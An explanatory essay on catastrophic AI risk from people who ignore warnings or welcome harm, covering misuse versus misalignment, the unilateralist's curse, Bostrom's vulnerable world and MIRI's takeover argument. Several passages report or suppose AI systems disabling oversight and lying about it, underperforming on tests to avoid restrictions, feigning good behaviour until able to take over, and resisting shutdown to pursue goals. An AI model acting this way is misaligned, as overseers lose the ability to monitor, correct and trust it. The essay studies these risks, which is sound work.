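# Whether a few people who ignore AI warnings, or welcome the outcome, could bring about catastrophe

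## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Companies, governments and academics have written a great deal about how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, up to human extinction. Much of this writing assumes that everyone involved wants to avoid one and that the danger lies in technical mistakes. A smaller body of work considers people who ignore warnings, accept the risk or would welcome the result.

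Suppose a company tests a new AI system before release and finds that it can switch off its monitoring software and then give a false account of what it did. The safety staff, most of the managers, and the outside experts who have seen the result want to stop the release. The chief executive and two colleagues want to go ahead, and they have the authority to do so. Releasing the system would be a unilateral action, a step that one actor can take without the consent of others who will bear its effects.

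Researchers have already seen a weak form of this test result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes laboratory work in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about having done so when the researchers confronted them.

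### Misalignment, misuse and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. This can happen because developers train a model on examples and feedback and cannot fully predict what it will learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at answering correctly. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. These are small alignment mistakes, in which people tried to build a system that does what they intend and did not succeed.

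Misuse means that people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, even though the system may work exactly as designed. Successful alignment does not remove this danger and may add to it. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) start from a narrow technical definition, by which a system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Such a system will work towards bad outcomes if the people directing it have thoughtless or malicious goals. A would-be dictator, for example, needs a system that obeys. They think this tradeoff between reducing the risk of misalignment and reducing the risk of misuse varies with the technique and the setting, and that some approaches to alignment could avoid it.

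Developers often use narrower definitions. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misuse and misalignment by the developer's intent. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm that the developer did not want; in misalignment, the system knowingly causes such harm. These definitions suit a company planning its own defences, since blocking a hostile user and restraining a hostile system take different tools. But neither definition covers a developer who wants the harm. Shah and colleagues would not call this case a structural risk either, because they reserve that term for harms that a change in one person's behaviour would not have prevented. They acknowledge that their areas of risk are not exhaustive. The broader definition of misuse covers a developer who wants the harm, but not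 one who merely accepts a chance of it.

Either route can lead to loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns AI agents taking over AI research, also counts temporary losses. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, a severe case would require capable systems, a propensity to use those capabilities against human control, and a setting in which people have given the systems enough access. People therefore contribute by giving that access, even when nobody means harm. They can also create the propensity by designing or instructing a system to undermine control. Their possible motives include malice, a belief that less human control would be better, and emotional attachment to AI systems.

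Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that one group may be in control of a situation while another has lost it. For example, if someone deliberately releases a system that nobody can recall, that person has achieved a goal while everyone else has lost control.

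### Warnings and the people who receive them

A warning is a test result, an incident, an internal objection or an expert statement that gives a decision-maker reason to expect serious harm. Some warnings are false alarms, meaning the harm would not have occurred even if nobody had acted. Present tests make it difficult to tell false alarms from real warnings. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, and in some experiments they scored lower on capability tests after learning that high scores would trigger restrictions. Tests can therefore miss a danger, and they may also overstate one if the model was given an instruction as extreme as "at all costs".

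People who go ahead after a warning do so from quite different states of mind:

- Some never take in the warning. It does not reach them, or they do not read it, or they do not grasp what it means.
- Some understand it and disbelieve it. They think the test was unrealistic, or that somebody will catch the problem in time.
- Some believe it and proceed. They accept that the danger is real and run it for the sake of something else, such as money, a discovery or a lead over a rival.
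- Some want the outcome that others fear.

Disregarding a warning means proceeding as before, whether from inattention, disbelief or acceptance of the risk. Welcoming the outcome means wanting, or judging good, a result that most people would call a catastrophe. These cases may look the same from outside, but they need different remedies. A clearer summary may be enough for someone who never understood the problem, and a better experiment may persuade a sceptic. Neither will stop someone who already believes the warning and accepts the risk; that person's incentives would have to change. Restricting access to the means of causing a catastrophe may be the only way to stop someone who wants one.

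People will not always fit into one group. An official who never reads the report may simply be inattentive, but if he left it unread because he suspected what was in it, he is closer to the people who believe the warning and proceed anyway.

An executive who thinks her AI system has a 5% chance of causing extinction, and builds it anyway, believes the warning. She builds it because she thinks a worse rival would otherwise build one first. Suppose she puts the rival's chance of causing extinction at 10%. If her system displaces the rival's, building it cuts the total risk from 10% to 5%. If the rival builds regardless and the two dangers are independent, the total rises to 14.5%. She may want the same outcome as everyone else, and the case against her may depend on whether she has judged the rival correctly.

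Successionism is the view that it would be good or acceptable for AI to replace humanity. A researcher who thinks AI heirs would be better than us holds a form of this view. Someone who thinks replacement would be good may work towards it, while someone who finds it only acceptable may do nothing to bring it about but see less reason than others to stop.

An omnicidal actor is a person or group that wants to kill all or nearly all humans. A terrorist may not want this. For example, he might release a pathogen to kill the people of one city and not believe the scientists who warn that it will spread further.

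The usual terms "accident" and "misuse" fit these cases badly. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), objected that "accident" suggests an unpredictable event even when the risk was obvious and people failed to take it seriously. In a reply, Seb Farquhar placed such negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. Steven Byrnes defended distinguishing an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who turned it on from one that does so as they wished, because newcomers tend to assume that every warning is about the second kind.

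Criminal law uses a finer scale: intent, oblique intent (harm as a known side effect), recklessness (a known risk of harm), negligence (a risk the person should have known about) and pure accident. The executive who accepts a 5% risk would count as reckless, though she would argue that the risk was worth taking.

### Sorting harms by accountability

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, wrote partly because most papers on such risks dealt with a single misaligned system. They borrowed a method from safety engineers, who draw trees of yes-or-no questions to make sure that they have covered every possible failure. Their tree starts from the assumption that AI has harmed society on a large scale, and then runs through five questions:

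1. Is there a unified group, such as a company or an army, that is primarily accountable for the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies together cut the value of the US stock market by over a trillion dollars in minutes.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected".
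3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend harm? If not, it is Type 4, "willful indifference".
5. Were they primarily state actors? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponization; if so, Type 6, state weaponization.

Separating Type 4 from Type 5 is useful here because it distinguishes people who accept a harm from people who seek it. Critch and Russell illustrate Type 4, wilful indifference, with an invented company called X-corp. Its automated testing system learns to gain users by getting them to cause problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that the company has too few checks on whether users benefit, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. One employee arranges an outside audit, but the auditors cannot interpret the system and find no fault, so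 the company continues as before.

X-corp also shows a weakness in the tree, because the questions about what "the creators" expected assume that everyone in a company expects the same thing. The worried employees anticipated harm, which points to Type 4. If the managers never took in the complaints, their expectations point to Type 3. The tree has no branch for a split between most of the people informed and the few who decide, as in the case of the failed safety test.

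### Sorting the killing of all humans by intent

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, cover a narrower set of events, omnicides, in which all or almost all humans are killed. They class an omnicide as unintentional if no intent to kill lay behind it, and otherwise sort it by who held the intent: states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. They put a case that fits several categories in the one listed first.

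An intent to kill some people is enough to make the whole event intentional. Critch and Tsimerman compare this with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which unplanned deaths that follow from a murder count as murder too. In their story about institutions, a robotics company in conflict with governments releases lethal pathogens and holds back a vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails and most of humanity dies. The motives in their story about individuals are revenge for past evils, a wish to end human suffering, a desire for dominance, and a "fresh start" in which AI replaces a flawed humanity.

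In the unintentional story, robots gain legal rights and become the main producers and consumers. Farmland earns more under solar panels than under crops. The humans protest, but they no longer have economic or political power, and most of those who remain starve. Nobody set out to kill them, but the label "unintentional" hides the fact that many people had accepted the process as an inevitable side effect of progress, and that the protests were unheeded warnings.

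The same thing happens when the AI intends the harm. If an executive releases a dangerous system after a failed test and the system then sets out to kill everyone, the case goes under AI, and the classification doesn't record her decision. The table places the hard cases in both trees.

| Person | Accountability tree | Omnicide tree |
|---|---|---|
| Official who never reads the report | No place, unless he helped create the technology | No place of his own |
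| Executive who expects a 5% chance of extinction | Type 4, although she may be far from indifferent | No place of her own |
| Researcher who prefers AI heirs | Type 3 on the researcher's own values, Type 5 on most other people's | Individuals, if the researcher wants people killed |
| Terrorist who takes over somebody else's system | Type 5 by his intent, Type 2 if its creators expected no major impact | Individuals |

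The researcher is the hardest to place, because both trees rely on a shared idea of what has gone wrong. A successionist who is asked whether the project threatens society can honestly answer no. The omnicide tree is based on killings rather than "harm", but Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. Their taxonomy therefore does not cover a successionist who hopes that humanity will dwindle peacefully while AI takes over.

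### What "aligned" can mean of a person

An AI system is "aligned" relative to the intentions of its designers or users. A person has no designer, so the word means nothing until someone specifies whose aims the person is being compared with. A chief executive's goals, for example, can fit the board's closely but the public's badly. Chin and colleagues apply the term to organisations, whose members have their own goals. They say an organisation stays in control only if its members' goals fit its higher-level goals, and each other, well enough.

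No person's aims could fit everyone's. Critch and Russell point out that a system's creators and users each want particular benefits from it, and that the rest of society has interests too. An imperfectly aligned human is therefore someone whose aims or judgement differ from what most others would want by enough to raise the risk of catastrophe. The phrase is an analogy with AI, not a diagnosis, and it can apply to someone with ordinary aims and poor judgement. It does not apply to every dissenter, since an engineer who blocks a dangerous release that all her colleagues favour disagrees with the majority but lowers the risk.

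How dangerous a person is depends as much on their power as on their character. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that no human can be trusted with the power that would come from controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. If they are right, a person who seems well aligned in any ordinary job could still be dangerous in control of AGI.

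### Where the views divide

One disagreement is about how many people would want a catastrophe. Krueger wrote that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but that most people are selfish enough to risk it for a large personal benefit. That would make the ordinary person who believes the warning and proceeds anyway a bigger worry than the fanatic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by contrast, describes significant uncertainty about how common motives for undermining human control are, and about whether people who have them could direct future AI systems to do so.

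People also dispute whether motives matter at all while alignment remains unsolved. Rob Bensinger, replying to Byrnes under Krueger's post, argued that if a would-be dictator fails to align his AI, the result should be classed as an accident, because his goals make no difference if he cannot achieve them. Motives would then matter mainly in determining who continues despite the danger. If alignment succeeds, however, the outcome depends on the goals of whoever directs the system.

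Others doubt that individuals are the right focus. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that some dangers, such as the effect of AI on nuclear deterrence, are neither misuse nor accidents. People who stress competition between companies or states expect that anyone who replaced a reckless executive would face the same rival and make the same choice. Those who think a few people are enough to cause a catastrophe expect that a different executive could have stopped.

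The sceptic who disbelieves the warning may also be right, and stopping for a false alarm has downsides. Better tests could narrow the disagreement with the sceptic, but they would do little to resolve the one with the successionist, who may expect the same outcome as everyone else and differ only on whether it is bad.

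## The view that a few people are enough

When three executives can release an AI system that most of their colleagues want to hold back, the majority's opinion makes no difference to the outcome. The view that a few people are enough to bring about a catastrophe starts from cases like this one. The argument has four steps:

1. One actor, whether a person, a company or a state, can take certain steps that affect everybody.
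2. The actors who could take such a step differ in how they judge it and in what they want.
3. Nobody else has to agree, so the step happens as soon as the most willing of them decides on it.
4. The chance that somebody decides on it therefore rises with the number who could, even if all of them mean well.

This implies only that somebody will probably act. A catastrophe would follow only if the action also did harm on that scale and nobody could undo or contain it in time.

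### The unilateralist's curse

The fourth step is the surprising one, because it does not require anyone to be reckless or selfish. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why it holds and call the effect the unilateralist's curse. In one of their hypothetical examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are common knowledge.

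People who hold this view also cite real cases. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, expecting them to do little harm and provide some hunting. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse is named after the "winner's curse" in auctions. Bidders estimate what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. If the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, so the winner overpays. The more bidders there are, the more likely it is that at least one has badly overestimated. In the unilateralist's curse, the most optimistic person likewise determines whether the action is taken, but everyone suffers the consequences.

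In the mathematical model, N actors each consider the same initiative. It has a true value V to the common good, which none of them knows. Each forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. If the initiative is harmful, so that V is negative, a single actor wrongly goes ahead with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The probability that at least one of the N does so is

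P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor wrongly goes ahead only if his error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. But the probability that at least one actor goes ahead is 58% with five actors and 97% with twenty.

These figures assume that the errors are independent. But people in the same field read the same papers and rely on the same tests, so they tend to be wrong together. This weakens the effect, because a second opinion based on the same evidence adds little to the chance that somebody will be unusually optimistic. The table shows the same example with half of each error's variance shared by all the actors, and then with identical errors.

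| Number of actors | Independent errors | Half of the variance shared | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 20 | 97% | 65% | 16% |

The unilateralist's curse does not arise if all actors make identical errors, because extra actors add no risk. But in that case everyone depends on the same evidence, so if twenty companies trust one flawed safety test, all twenty may release a dangerous system.

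Self-interest makes it more likely that someone will proceed. Suppose that each actor in the example also expects a private benefit, such as profit or fame, worth 1 to him. He will go ahead unless he estimates the public value at below −1, which gives him an even chance of proceeding. The probability that at least one of five proceeds is then 97%. A person who welcomes the outcome is a more extreme case, because he may go ahead even if he estimates the consequences accurately.

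### Proposed remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for people who are acting for the common good and could each start or spoil an initiative alone. Under this principle, each person should become less willing to act alone, by enough that the group would no longer be expected to act too often. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

The actors can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. If this works, it removes their disagreement. However, they may not know who the others are, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous, as with the airborne virus. People also go on disagreeing after hearing all the evidence.

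Alternatively, each actor can correct for the curse alone. His decision makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against the initiative, in which case he is the most optimistic person in the group and has probably overestimated its value. He should therefore judge what the initiative is worth as if his estimate were the highest, much as a careful bidder at an auction offers less than his first valuation. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious to be if the true values of initiatives also follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each actor should go ahead only if his estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two actors, or 1 when there are four.

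In the earlier example, where the initiative's true value is −1, there is a 50% chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead if each acts whenever their estimate of the value is above zero. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts this chance to 9%. If the true value is +1 instead, the higher threshold reduces the chance that somebody goes ahead only slightly, from nearly 100% to 94%. But to calculate a suitable threshold, the actors need a good idea of how many others there are and how large their errors tend to be, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people could usually do the calculation.

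The remaining approach asks people to defer to the group in their actions but keep their own opinions, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a silly rule would work, such as letting the tallest person decide, because tall people are no more optimistic than anyone else. More practical rules are to follow existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote among those able to act, or, if they cannot communicate, to act only if a majority would probably vote in favour. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, so that they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

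A vote requires deciding who should take part. Limiting it to those able to act may bias the result, because some people who judged the initiative a bad idea will never have acquired the means to carry it out. In AI, this would exclude a researcher who stopped building advanced systems because she thought them too dangerous, while her former colleagues kept their votes. Bostrom and colleagues see a case for including everyone the decision would affect and a case for excluding anyone who intends to ignore the result, but they don't settle either question.

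All these remedies rely on good will. An executive who has misjudged a risk might reconsider if she realized that she is probably the most optimistic person in her industry. A successionist could agree that he is in a minority and still reject the majority's idea of the common good. Somebody who wants to cause mass death has no reason to comply. Stopping such people requires arrangements that prevent one person from acting alone.

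### How many people must agree

Suppose that five people each have a 10% chance of favouring a dangerous step, independently of each other. The chance that the step goes ahead depends on how many of them have to agree. If n people each favour it with probability p, the binomial formula gives the chance that at least k of them do:

P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n.

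Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. With five people at 10% each, the chance is 41% if one is enough, 8.1% if two must agree and 0.9% if three must. Requiring a second person to agree cuts the risk by about 80%, and requiring a third cuts the remaining risk by about 90%.

Decisions about AI differ in how many people have to agree:

- Releasing a model's weights is closest to the case in which one is enough. Weights are the numbers that a developer obtains by training a model, and anybody who has them and enough computing power can run the model or alter it. Once somebody has published them, nobody can recall every copy. The actors who count are all the organisations that hold weights with the dangerous capability, along with any insider or thief who could copy them.
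- Starting a large training run takes chips, electricity, money and skilled staff, so several people inside a company usually have to cooperate. Unless the law says otherwise, nobody outside it has to consent. For the rest of the world, one willing company is enough.
- Launching a product under board approval resembles the case in which three out of five must agree, provided that the board sees the evidence and is free to refuse.

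The last condition matters because correlated errors weaken this safeguard, just as they weaken the curse. If all five directors hear about the product only from the chief executive and adopt his opinion, the chance of approval is 10% whether the rules require one vote or five. Similarly, requiring three signatures on a release form offers little protection if the second and third people sign because the first did.

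Boards also give less protection when there are many companies. Suppose that five companies could each launch the dangerous system, and that each needs the votes of three of its five board members. If each member independently has a 10% chance of favouring a launch, the chance that at least one company launches is 4%. With twenty such companies it rises to 16%. These risks are still far lower than if one executive with the same 10% chance decided for each company, which would give 41% for five companies and 88% for twenty. Competition could remove much of the benefit of boards, since news that one company intends to launch may change the votes at the others.

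### When many people hold the means

If the means of causing a catastrophe became easy to obtain, a large population could contain many people who might cause one alone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. He thinks hundreds of cities might have been destroyed, because a small fraction of people would use such a bomb out of hatred, for extortion, because of a delusion or just to see what would happen.

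His hypothesis is that technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from committing crimes, no global body can reliably solve problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

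Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. This estimate is a guess. Nearly all of them are harmless at present because they lack the means.

Bostrom suggests that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to cause such devastation, would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require. Suppose that 10,000 people are willing to attack and that the number needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the group to 5,000 prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between 5,000 and 10,000, which has a probability of about 7.5%.

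The conclusion changes if only a few people have access to the technology. Bostrom notes that a new biological method might at first require specialised equipment, so that only the staff of certain laboratories could misuse it. Screening them would reduce the risk and buy time. He also points out that a motive found in one person in a million is not very alarming if only a handful of actors can launch a nuclear strike. The danger there comes from incentives that affect ordinary people, such as fear that the other side will strike first. By the same reasoning, if only a few companies can build the most dangerous AI systems, the ordinary ambition and judgement of their leaders matter more than rare fanatics. Fanatics become more important once many people have copies of the systems.

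Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modelled how long a civilisation would last as more people gained the means to end it. He counts a civilisation as having ended when it can no longer communicate across interstellar space, and says the model would work equally well for extinction. If E actors have the means and each has a probability P of using it in a given year, the chance that the civilisation survives y years is (1 − P)ᴱʸ. This has the same form as the unilateralist's curse, with each actor getting a new chance to act every year. The median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years.

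In a later paper, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) gave the example of 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to end civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. Civilisation's median survival time would be 231 years, or 23 years with 30,000 such biologists.

The median time to catastrophe may also be the wrong figure to plan by. If 10,000 actors each have a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the median is about 700 years, but the risk reaches 1% after 10 years. If one capable person is certain to act within the year, it makes no difference how responsible the others are.

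In his model, Sotos assumes that the actors are independent, that E and P stay constant, and that the first attempt always succeeds. Real attempts often fail. Defences may also improve, which Sotos treats as a reduction in E. To suggest how large E might become, he searched a database of biomedical papers published between 2008 and 2015 and found almost 180,000 author names on five or more papers about genetic techniques. He did not claim that these people could end civilisation, and said that far fewer were engineering organisms.

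The model's greatest weakness is its value for P, which covers accidents and folly as well as malice. Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low for people with this knowledge, but he has no data to estimate it from. If the true figure were one in a billion, the median survival time with 3,000 biologists would be 231,000 years. The model is therefore better evidence that the number of capable people matters than of how long civilisation will last.

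It also seems to contradict Bostrom on the value of having fewer dangerous people, since halving E doubles the median survival time. The difference depends largely on how high the initial risk is. If 30,000 actors each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing catastrophe each year, the risk over a century is 95%, and halving their number reduces it only to 78%. With 300 actors, the risk is 3%, and halving their number reduces it to 1.5%.

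Sotos uses the same arithmetic to argue that an AI superior to humans in almost every field would add little to the danger. If it were as likely to act as any one of the 3,000 biologists, it would shorten the median survival time by 28 days. He then equates an AI with a 5% chance per year of ending civilisation to about 50,000 people with a one-in-a-million chance each. That would reduce the median from 231 years to about 13, so his conclusion that AI adds little depends on there already being many capable people. He expects narrower software to help increase their number by making biotechnology easier to use.

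Bostrom's general remedies are policing that could stop nearly anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction, and much stronger global governance. He imagines a world in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world economic output. He acknowledges very serious possible downsides but does not try to weigh them. One is that the few people in charge would gain enormous power, which would recreate the original problem. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

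### Objections from institutions and from history

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions already deal with much of the problem. For example, most cities could afford to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, so the curse seems to guarantee that one will. Armstrong finds it very unlikely that a city would continue over the rest of the world's objections, because countries have long experience of negotiating such matters. Other institutions make good use of overconfidence. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, since later trials are designed to catch the dangers. Markets also depend on entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people consider worthless, even though most people are usually right.

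Armstrong thinks the curse remains important in three areas: small risks of extreme harm, activities with weak regulation, and new technologies. For example, scientists who made influenza viruses more dangerous in order to study them relied on the usual internal reviews, which nobody had designed to deal with pandemic risk. He wrote that future AI belongs to all three. His response therefore removes many everyday examples from the argument but leaves the AI example. How far his response still applies depends on what regulators and companies have done since 2016.

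A broader objection is that unilateral action has usually been good. The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did great good by defying those around them, including Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. According to the essay, people already face plenty of obstacles to acting alone: the wish to fit in, loyalty to friends, punishment, and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. A general principle of conformity would add to these obstacles and slow progress, so people who want to prevent an action should argue from the specific harm it would cause.

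Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. They say it is not at all clear that following their principle throughout history would have made the world better, because mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that the principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church, and called this embarrassing for their argument.

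They offer several explanations. Successes may be easier to remember than failures. People in the past may have been too deferential, so that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. If people are still too deferential, removing the curse alone could make things worse. Or humanity may have been lucky. The draft compares the many separate decisions to pursue new knowledge to one large bet on science. If that comparison is right, a long run of good results is weaker evidence than it seems.

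The famous cases are also a poor guide to a step that could cause a catastrophe. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would have wasted some time washing their hands, and they could have stopped. Tubman opposed people who were not seeking the common good, so the model of well-meaning actors who make different errors does not fit her case. History provides far more support for tolerating lone initiatives whose failures are small and reversible than for letting one company risk everyone's lives, because nobody would be left to record that kind of failure.

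Lone dissenters also give warnings and stop disasters. The essay's list includes Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that an alarm of incoming American missiles was false. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. He would presumably have lost an imagined vote among the officials who could have leaked them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the result may change if the public votes too. Similarly, an employee who reveals that an AI system has failed a safety test may be outvoted by her colleagues but supported by most of the people the system would endanger.

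A majority's agreement can also be weaker evidence than it looks. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagined a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from the same guru, while the other 10% have many different beliefs but all agree that he is wrong. The minority's agreement might be better evidence, because its members reached it separately. The commenter proposed that people think for themselves but act together, which is close to Bostrom and colleagues' slogan.

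One way to protect dissenters is to make stopping easier than starting. A company could require several people to approve a release but let any one of them halt it. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a veto creates its own problem, since the most pessimistic person then decides. Suppose an initiative has a true value of +1 and five people judge it with the same errors as before. If all five must agree, it goes ahead only 42% of the time, compared with 97% under majority voting. Whether that is too cautious depends on what is lost by waiting. Postponing a product for a month to repeat a safety test may do little harm, but vetoing a vaccine during an epidemic could lead to many deaths.

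## The view that a misaligned system is the main danger, whoever builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it would make almost no difference who released a dangerous AI system, or what they wanted, if the system were far more intelligent than humans. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. They made their case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

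MIRI's *The Problem*, a separate essay that Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed, gives the reasoning in detail. It concerns artificial superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. Training rewards a system's outputs rather than setting its goals directly, so many different goals could produce the same good behaviour while the system is weak and closely supervised. MIRI compares this with evolution, which favoured humans who left more descendants but gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste served reproduction only until people invented junk food.

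Testing may not reveal that a system is misaligned. MIRI compares such testing to judging whether someone would abuse high office by giving him power in a board game while he knows you are watching. A superintelligent system with the wrong goals would do best to behave well until it had a real chance to take over. The first realistic test could therefore come only at that point, with no chance to try again if the system failed it.

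Developers could fail by choosing a bad goal, or by failing to get their chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers the second failure more fundamental, so its argument doesn't depend on the builder's motives. A dictator who wanted to rule the world and a charity that wanted to cure cancer would each end up with a system that pursued some other goal. An AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest", Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, part of the book's online supplement.

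*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts what would happen if AI were built with anything like present methods. A commenter on *The IABIED statement is not literally true* compared the book's title to the claim that over a billion people would die if a major nuclear power launched most of its missiles. It would be pedantic to object that the missiles might all land in the ocean. MIRI thinks safe methods exist in principle but could take several generations of researchers to find. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction at over 90% if governments do not intervene aggressively.

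A reviewer in Lawfare called the book's thesis unproven. He or she thought it depended on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

### Why power helps with most goals

MIRI expects a system with an unintended goal to be lethal rather than merely useless because of instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means help with almost any final goal. Stockfish, the top chess program, captures pieces because this helps it win, not because it hates its opponent. Likewise, a system directed at some result in the world will usually achieve more of it if it keeps running, keeps its present goal and controls more resources. Humans could switch it off or build a rival, and they use land and energy that it could put to other purposes. Even if people posed no threat, its factories might give off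 enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, discusses a mathematical version of the argument by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who treat power as the ability to reach valuable states. For example, suppose a system can either accept a shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or keep running, which leaves it a choice of nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes in a random order, there is a 90% chance that the one it ranks highest requires it to keep running. But training does not pick goals at random, and the calculation doesn't show that the system would harm anyone to stay on.

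Thorstad thinks the usual arguments run together three claims:

- Power would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Only the last claim implies a catastrophe, and it does not follow from the others. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A slightly misaligned system, such as one that overvalued green tea, might have similar scruples. To be as dangerous as MIRI expects, it would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this concern.

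Whether a system would have such scruples depends on its training, so the objection depends on how badly training can fail. Thorstad accepts that training sometimes fails. One system, rewarded for leaving few dry tomatoes in view, learned to put a bucket over its head. He points out that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand morality much better. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about a superintelligent system, because GPT-4o had no power to give anyone tumours and, as MIRI observes, an AI can answer an ethics test as its developers would like without having human values.

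Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the idea of instrumental convergence contains some truth but may be of limited use for prediction. Without knowing an agent's final goals, we cannot always tell which of its options gives it more power. For instance, a fortune and a seat in parliament are each useful for things the other is not. But Tarsney finds the idea more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, so his objection is weakest for superintelligence, the case that worries MIRI.

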